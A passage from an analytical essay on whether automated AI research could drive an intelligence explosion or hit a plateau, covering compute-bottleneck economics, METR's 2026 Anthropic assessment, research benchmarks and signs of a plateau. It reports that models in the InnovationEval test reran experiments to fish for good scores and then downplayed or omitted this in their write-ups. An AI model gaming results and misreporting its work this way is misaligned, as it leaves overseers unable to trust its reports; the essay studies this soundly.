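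General ability could level off even with r well above 1, because gains in efficiency don't necessarily bring broader skills. Another version of Cunningham and colleagues' model covers the case raised earlier, in which research skills accelerate while broader ones lag behind.

### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

Automated researchers would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million of them, assuming that expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's models. But these researchers would also need computing power to test their ideas, and a software-only loop doesn't add any chips.

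How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm gains almost nothing from extra drivers without extra cars, so for drivers and cars σ is close to zero. A farm can often use machines in place of workers, so there σ is higher. If E is the computing power available for experiments, and it matters as much as labour does, then

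research effort = (½ · E^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If E and L both start at 1, research effort is also 1. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and ten times as much labour gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times the research effort. Unlimited labour would only double it. Even that gain fades, because ideas keep getting scarcer after research effort stops rising, as they do for a human team of fixed size.

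A modest change in σ, which nobody has measured well, can move the limit from a minor speed-up to a dramatic one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a case in which ρ is −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. Unlimited labour then speeds up progress about 30-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If computing power and researchers can easily replace each other, the companies should have bought much more computing power per employee, and they did. The estimate of σ came out at 2.58, which would imply that a shortage of chips would not stop the loop.

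Whitfill and Wu then measured research inputs differently. An experiment may have to be nearly as large as the newest models to be informative, so they considered how many experiments of that size a company can run. Chips were getting cheaper, but models were growing so quickly that the price of each frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

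The 27 observations, one for each company in each year, are too few to decide between the two estimates. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant over the decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments, which would make the ratio nine to one. If the true ratio stayed constant, getting its value wrong would not matter, but if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

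In the middle case, σ = 1, adding labour can increase research output without limit, but each addition helps less. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the loop then accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's weight in research is above 1. If companies spend sensibly, this weight should match labour's share of their costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that labour makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that weight, even the highest central estimate of r, 1.9, gives a product of only about 0.6. So an explosion on a fixed number of chips seems to require that labour can replace computing power more easily than this case assumes.

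Forethought answers that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. This helps less than it sounds, because better software increases the effective size of frontier models by the same proportion, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same. Better extrapolation is more promising. A company that can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth as large can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed, so it doesn't affect their conclusion. If automated researchers kept getting better at extrapolation, the bottleneck would ease, and researchers have already made some accurate predictions from very small runs.

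### Do the easy gains depend on the hardware?

Nesov combines the ceiling and the shortage of chips. He suspects that automated researchers would mainly find the software improvements that a given amount of computing power makes easy, in months instead of years. After that, progress would have to wait for more chips or for ideas that take AI about as long to find as they take people, unless one of the easy gains led to a breakthrough.

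Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this possibility. Let T be training compute, and let ability equal T multiplied by whichever is smaller, A or T. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises ability from 10 to 100, but raising A to a million adds nothing more. Doubling T to 20 then raises ability to 400, because the software, A, is already good enough to use the extra compute. Progress would then depend on the supply of chips, while automation kept the software good enough to use them.

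A small experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe offers some support for Nesov. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, whereas the returns on spending on human labour declined much less. The agents may have lacked the skill to go further, so this is only weak evidence of a hardware limit.

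A good objection is that companies may have found software that needs more and more chips because they were buying more and more chips. They had little reason to look for improvements that work with a fixed supply. University laboratories have to look for such improvements, and they do find some. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would presumably look for them too.

If Nesov is right, the height of the plateau depends on how fast computing power grows. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), he calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. Cheaper computing accounted for only about 1.4-fold a year, and the rest came from higher spending. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubts that anyone would spend $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative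 commercial success. If spending stops growing, computing power would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase projected for 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

Some readers of the essay expected a milder slowdown. One thought chip production would keep expanding even if investment cooled, and estimated later growth at about 1.56-fold a year. Another expected AI progress to slow later than hardware, with no obvious change until 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to learn how to use the chips they have just bought.

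The newer figures show no slowdown yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, while AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold. But these companies still depend largely on investors, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Nesov has since suggested another limit, the machines that print the most advanced chips, and expects there to be about 700 of them by 2030. Each gigawatt of new AI computing a year occupies 3.5 machines, so they could supply at most 200 gigawatts a year. A limit that high makes an abrupt stop around 2028 look less likely than the 2025 essay suggested. The basic arithmetic still holds, though, because no industry can more than double its spending every year for long.

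### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close the present loop is to sustaining itself, meaning that progress would accelerate without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that the loop becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated.

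The technology writer Ramez Naam believes the shortfall is much larger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology and accepts that it is already superhuman at some narrow tasks. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up even the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

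The dispute depends heavily on how much AI helps researchers. On the scale Cunningham and colleagues use, a loop five to ten times too weak corresponds to a total productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points, instead of fourfold. A gain of that size is quite plausible, since technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues also cite.

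Naam's argument is more convincing about the recent past than about the next few years. An average over 16 points hides any increase along the way, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point is now worth more than it used to be. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports a later METR estimate that Anthropic's models made two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace in a single year, mostly because of AI assistance. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

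A shortage of data and tasks that are hard to automate could still slow the loop. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. This should affect AI research less than fields such as biology, because AI results can be checked quickly. For tasks that are hard to automate, they cite a model in which growth can still become explosive if automation spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. They have no data on which tasks will take longest to automate. Overall, they judge that a path to an explosion exists and fits the evidence so far.

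Some people who expect that outcome agree with the sceptics about the weaknesses of current models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he says he has spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way both views could be right. A system built to raise benchmark scores might come across a fast-learning algorithm of the kind discussed earlier, and narrow progress would then turn into broad progress quite suddenly.

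The two METR researchers who worked on the paper list several ways an acceleration could fade out, including shortages of data, chips and experiments, and skills that help only with AI research. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better estimates would require figures that AI companies have mostly kept private, especially how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

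## What do the measurements of 2026 show, and how would a plateau be recognised?

AI companies keep most of the relevant figures private, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of its own. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best public evidence that a plateau is not close.

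### Progress at twice the earlier rate

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

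The main measurement uses Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval comes from one way of analysing the data, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

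METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The speed-up surprised some specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

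Outsiders can't check the most important parts of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations. The team was also small, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, and held only about fifteen interviews. One member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

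Unpublished evidence may make the case for acceleration stronger than the public evidence suggests. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up of its research at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

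### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI quoted by Mowshowitz, projected from the company's figures that Claude would lead its internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

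If that happens, the research loop will be nearly closed, but the share of work that AI leads can reach 100% whether the remaining improvements are large or small.

Figures on code are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In an October securities filing, it put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but nothing in METR's results suggests that research sped up fivefold between spring and summer. An engineer who can get a thousand lines of code with almost no effort will ask for many programs that were not worth writing before.

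The extra code still has some value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to the eightfold figure. He assumed that a line of code was as useful as before 2025 and allowed for coding being only part of a researcher's job. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. This is Kwa's personal view, and some of his colleagues disagree.

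Companies can also ask their staff how much faster they work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic survey of this kind and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at judging how much faster they work. Anthropic's report had also counted a missing response as a "no".

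### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If overall progress has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. She works at METR but was not involved in the Anthropic assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Progress comes from better software and more computing power. Suppose each used to supply half of it, and computing power is still growing at the old rate. For the rate of progress to double, software has to supply one and a half times the old total, so it must improve three times as fast as before. If software used to supply two thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

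Software improvements in turn require both labour and experiments. Cotra uses the middle case from the previous section, where σ = 1, and assumes that the two are about equally important. Research output then grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up in software takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that after several months the necessary boost is tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for every day that passes. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold, though the problems with staff surveys apply here too.

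Her arithmetic bears on the dispute about whether a shortage of chips would hold back automated researchers. If σ were 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. But METR's central estimate requires software to improve more than twice as fast, even after subtracting the fifth of the acceleration that METR credits to other causes. On these simple assumptions, a shortage of chips can't limit research as much as a σ of 0.5 implies. The lower estimate of 1.4, however, is consistent with a σ of 0.5.

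Cotra then extends the trend. As models improve, they speed up researchers further, who improve the models sooner, and an extrapolation she calls "naive" reaches superintelligence within a year. It assumes that r stays high enough for each round of progress to produce the next, and that progress has no ceiling. It also starts from one year of data from one company, on tasks that graders can check.

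### Where automated researchers still fail

Tests of whole research projects give very different results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too late to be in the training data of the two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, and neither had internet access. Each model received 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time, enough to run eight chips for about sixteen days, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

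Neither model found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. This fell to 15% when the comparison used similar running times and excluded the gains that Epoch ruled out of scope. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their working notes show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 wrote that some of its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. An automated loop that accepted such results would accumulate useless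 changes, so people or a much stricter test would have to check the results.

The models had trouble both coming up with new ideas and making them work. GPT-6 Astra, which had apparently memorised details of SDPO, got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate trial, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and it also fell short.

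InnovationEval used a single human invention, and Epoch picked one that had already succeeded. Most human researchers given 3,000 chip-hours would also fail to find a training method as good as SDPO. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same problem and budget. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

A second study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026), tested agents on broader questions. It gave them the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or looked them up. The original researchers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both.

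The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They received automated reviews that identified many of the faults the human reviewers later found, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

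Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that the papers came from AI and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Two members of the core team, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are well known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society gradually. They recruited collaborators with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their first ideas. One reader objected that some of the failures, such as poor budgeting, may have come from the software that ran the agents rather than the models. That objection seems sound, and it suggests that some of these weaknesses will be quite easy to fix.

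Epoch also tests new models on its own staff's work. In November 2026 it gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks of this kind. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of employees, even though the six included the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index. A rise on the index is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model does a whole job.

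Google's published statements seem to conflict. Its October safety report for one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it also found that AI is automating some components while people remain involved. But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true if AI has sped up many steps but slower ones still set the overall pace. The interview is also promotional, whereas the safety report had to support a judgement about risk.

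METR's assessment can be reconciled with these failures, because METR studied researchers and AI working together, while InnovationEval and the study by Kirgis and colleagues tested AI working alone. Even at Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". Companies also have stronger models than outsiders can test, and far more computing power to run them. Most likely, AI has greatly sped up the parts of research whose results can be checked, while people still choose the direction.

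### Why fast progress does not rule out a ceiling

The measurements of 2026 are strong evidence that progress has not already levelled off. They also make a stall at the abilities of mid-2026, one of Anthropic's three possible futures, look less likely than it did in June. But they are much weaker evidence against a plateau in 2028, because a plateau caused by automation would follow a period of very fast progress.

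Suppose the current recipe allows a thousand useful improvements, and people have found 200 of them, at 50 a year. AI then helps them find 100 in the next year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. An inspector who visited during the third year would find no bottleneck. But only 100 improvements remain after that year, and if the pace doubles again to 800 a year, they will last about six weeks. In practice, improvements would probably get harder to find before they ran out, so some warning is likely, though automation would shorten it.

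A plateau becomes much more likely if automated researchers stay bad at open-ended work while AI takes over all the checkable work. InnovationEval and the two-paper study cannot show that this weakness will last, because they took place while models were improving quickly and tested agents that newer models have already replaced. How quickly scores on such tests rise over the next year will be more informative than the low scores of 2026.

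### What else could look like a plateau?

A benchmark can stop being useful long before models stop improving. If a model's score rises from 95% to 98%, the gain is only three points, although the model makes 60% fewer mistakes. If the answer key is wrong on 2% of the questions, 98% may be the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. An index that combines many tests partly avoids these problems, but not if models approach the maximum on most of the tests. METR warns that the benchmarks Anthropic relies on are increasingly saturated. Evaluators need harder tests to tell saturation from a plateau. If new models do much better than old ones on those tests, progress has continued.

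Gaps between training runs can also make progress seem to stop. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored almost six points above the company's earlier trend, or about five months' progress at the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7, a less capable model released afterwards, landed almost exactly on the old trend. Someone who compared only those two releases would have concluded that Anthropic's models were getting worse.

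A jump can also be mistaken for a lasting acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for the Mythos result. One was chance, since a single model is weak evidence of a trend. Another was an unusually large increase in Anthropic's training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much larger model. A company can bring progress forward by building a bigger model early, but it can't keep increasing model size at that rate.

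The public also sees only part of what companies have built. Mowshowitz says that, from released models alone, one could argue that the pace had stepped up once, at Mythos, and had not otherwise changed. Unreleased models made that argument hard to maintain, and together with recent releases they raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A company might hold back a model because it is dangerous, expensive to run or more valuable for internal research. Public progress could then slow while private progress speeds up, and that would be a particularly bad time to conclude that the danger had passed.

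A shortage of chips or money is harder to distinguish from a plateau, because it can also stop progress inside the companies. If supply recovers and a company's models become more capable in general soon after it doubles its computing power, the method still had room to improve. So far supply has not been the problem. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

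### Earlier predictions of a wall

Several people have announced the end of rapid progress too early. In November 2024, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Other outlets reported that new models at the largest companies had fallen short of expectations. The next month, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained with much more reinforcement learning. It solved about a quarter of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics on which earlier models had scored below 2%.

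Sutskever may well have been right about pretraining. The mistake was to treat one ingredient of the recipe as the whole of it.

A second round of such claims followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users found it disappointing, and commentators asked whether AI had stopped getting much better. A month earlier, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The commentators were judging the field by one product, which OpenAI had designed to be cheap enough for hundreds of millions of people to use.

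A more recent limit has also eased, and it matters more for this scenario because it concerns learning from experience. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which measures whether a model improves at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the results suggested that AI struggled to do so. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that two Gemini 4 models and Fable 5.2, from the next generation, were the first to improve substantially over ten games. Improving at one board game falls far short of learning a profession, but a claim that current methods can't produce learning from experience now needs more support than it did in July.

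A future warning could still be right, even though these were wrong. After the pretraining scare, developers still had a second stage of training that they had barely used. The recipe may not contain many more untapped sources of improvement that large, and automated researchers would use them up faster.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from 2026, makes a more careful prediction about reinforcement learning itself. It uses METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. This length had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company that raises this share from 1% to 50% gets a fiftyfold increase in reinforcement learning, but it can then double the share only once more. Any further increase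 has to come from a larger total budget.

This is a prediction of slower growth, not a plateau, but it gives a cause and a date, so people can check it. The Anthropic data have so far shown faster growth, though on a different measure.

### Signs of a real plateau

One disappointing model would not be enough to show a plateau. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's index would rise about 26 points a year, or about four points every two months, and Mythos Preview differed from the earlier trend by more than that. But if the company's best model stayed at the same level for six months, it would fall about 13 points behind the expected rise, which is much harder to explain by chance. A year without improvement would be stronger evidence, especially if several companies showed the same pattern.

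The following signs would together make a strong case:

1. The best models at several companies, including unreleased ones, stop improving on new and difficult tests for about a year, while the companies spend more on experiments and AI labour than before. Slow progress with shrinking budgets would not count.
2. AI systems do almost all the in-paradigm research, but their scores on tests such as InnovationEval barely rise. If people still do a large share of the routine work, progress may simply be waiting for them.
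3. Models keep getting better at whatever they train on, but not at work that developers deliberately kept out of training. For example, if one model needed 10,000 practice tasks to become competent at insurance claims and a model three generations later needs just as many for a similar job, general ability has hardly moved.
4. Large training runs repeatedly fall short of the company's own forecasts, and adding more computing power doesn't close the gap.
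5. Most new releases offer the same abilities at a lower price.

The third sign is the most direct because it measures ability on unfamiliar work, which is central to the definition of general intelligence used here. It is also the easiest to invalidate by accident, since a developer that writes a billion training tasks may unknowingly include some that closely resemble the test. The fifth sign is weak by itself because prices also fall when progress is fast.

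Narrow skills and sales can both keep growing after general ability has levelled off, so a model proving a famous theorem or a company doubling its revenue would not rule out a plateau. Better evidence against one would be a model that learned new kinds of work from fewer and fewer examples, or an automated researcher that invented a method as good as SDPO without having seen it.

Outsiders can watch the prices and run some of the tests on released models. But the first, second and fourth signs depend on unreleased models, internal budgets and forecasts. Unless companies have to report these, the public might learn of a plateau many months after the companies' own staff.

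## What could AI systems do at such a plateau?

AI systems at a plateau would be at least as capable as the best models of late 2026, since companies would keep what they had already built. Those models are hard to rank against people. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's strongest public model "almost" AGI, meaning that it nearly matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. His definition leaves out most whole jobs and the ability to learn unfamiliar work, so it is easier to meet than one that includes them.

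An AI system's ability is "jagged" if it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find similar or easier. According to Mollick, the gaps are no longer just simple errors and made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe.

### Checks and practice

Two properties of a task explain much of this unevenness: how quickly and reliably someone can check the result, and how much practice data exists, meaning examples or exercises a model can learn from.

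| | Plenty of practice data | Little practice data |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Proving a stated theorem, calculating in theoretical physics, writing software to a specification | Playing a newly invented game, designing a protein that binds to a given target |
| Hard to check | Writing an essay, designing a clear chart, giving legal advice | Choosing a research programme, opening a new field of mathematics, negotiating a treaty |

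Models are strongest at work in the top left cell and weakest in the bottom right. When a computer can check the work, a shortage of practice data is often temporary, because an automated research loop can generate exercises. Checkable skills can also improve quickly. Epoch AI found that in six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

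Proteins are harder than programs because they have to be tested in a laboratory. According to *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets. An 11% success rate is useful to a biologist, but somebody had to make and test all 322. Because of that lab work, a model can't practise on millions of proteins the way it practises on millions of programs.

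Tasks can also move from one row to the other. Specialists once needed months to check a long proof. Mathematicians can now have a model write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step, which has made research mathematics one of the easiest subjects to check.

### Proofs, calculations and code

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had developed it with Claude over about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of a function that controls how the prime numbers are spread out lie on a single line, apart from a simple set that mathematicians already understood. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and a standard estimate of that number is off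 by only 38,263. The proof guarantees that the error stays comparably small however far one counts.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979, known as VP versus VNP. It concerns how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. The determinant of a table with 100 rows and 100 columns takes around a million steps. The permanent is the same sum with every minus sign changed to a plus. The proofs show that the permanent is much harder to compute, because the number of steps it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

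These problems were precisely stated, and people had chosen them long before. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply many of the initial strategies. But AI systems contribute more than persistence. In May, one disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Toby Ord told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the result was impressive because it linked two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related.

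In theoretical physics, models are now about as good at routine research calculations as the leading specialists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems with answers that are easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of $2.33, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without internet access, Astra still solved 46, apparently because it had memorised much of the research literature. Several of its answers looked wrong until the physicists who had set the problems found errors in their own solutions.

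Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result using known techniques. They had advised contributors to publish important open problems instead of donating them to the test. The one problem that Astra missed was to find the equation that had produced a given curve, and none of the five agents in the study could solve it.

Software is the other great success. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens to try Astra on all the practical work its staff could think of, and judged it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Enthusiasts with early access are not the most neutral judges, but their verdict is consistent with how much code AI now writes at the leading companies. Computer security belongs in the same cell, since an attack either works or fails.

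Ability varies even between mathematics and software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but scored three points below Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index. Models also still do poorly on the hardest professional work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested them on tasks from eleven valuable fields, including chip design, software engineering, finance and law, and the best model scored 12%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so a low score doesn't mean that models fail at ordinary work in those fields.

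### Work that is hard to judge

Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work covers more of the bottom row. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Reviewers graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%.

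A manager would have rejected or sent back all of that work. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it limited the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a human designer made a simple one. Both errors would be easy to fix once noticed, but neither would crash a program or make a test fail.

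*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model passed the November round, again, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. If the rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month, so this weakness may not be permanent. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

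Chandra and colleagues describe a similar weakness in physics. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in a research project, after somebody has built a theory, found a good question about it and made that question calculable. If the problem proves too hard, a good physicist finds an easier one that is just as interesting. In their experience, agents are poor at changing direction like this, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues admit that they can't quantify these impressions and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

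Ord points out in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that more mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that settled one statement every microsecond would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Somebody therefore has to find the important questions without generating all the unimportant ones. Ord adds that a yes-or-no question contains all the information in the eventual theorem except one bit, the answer, so finding the question can be half the work or more.

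He values new fields even more than good questions. Probability theory and the geometry of curved spaces each gave mathematicians a language for problems they had been unable to state. Euclid could have learned the main ideas of curved geometry in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis writes that one of his own theorems was straightforward to state exactly and to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and inventing the concepts that made it easy to express.

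Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this. Nobody has a good benchmark for asking questions, and for the same reason developers have no good way to reward the skill in training. This may be less of an obstacle than he suggests. A developer could score a new definition by how much it shortens the proofs of theorems that mathematicians already care about, and a proof checker could measure that automatically. The score would miss ideas whose value lies in questions nobody has asked yet, which are the ideas Ord cares about most. But training on it would probably teach models to do some of the work he reserves for people.

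### Trained skill and general quickness

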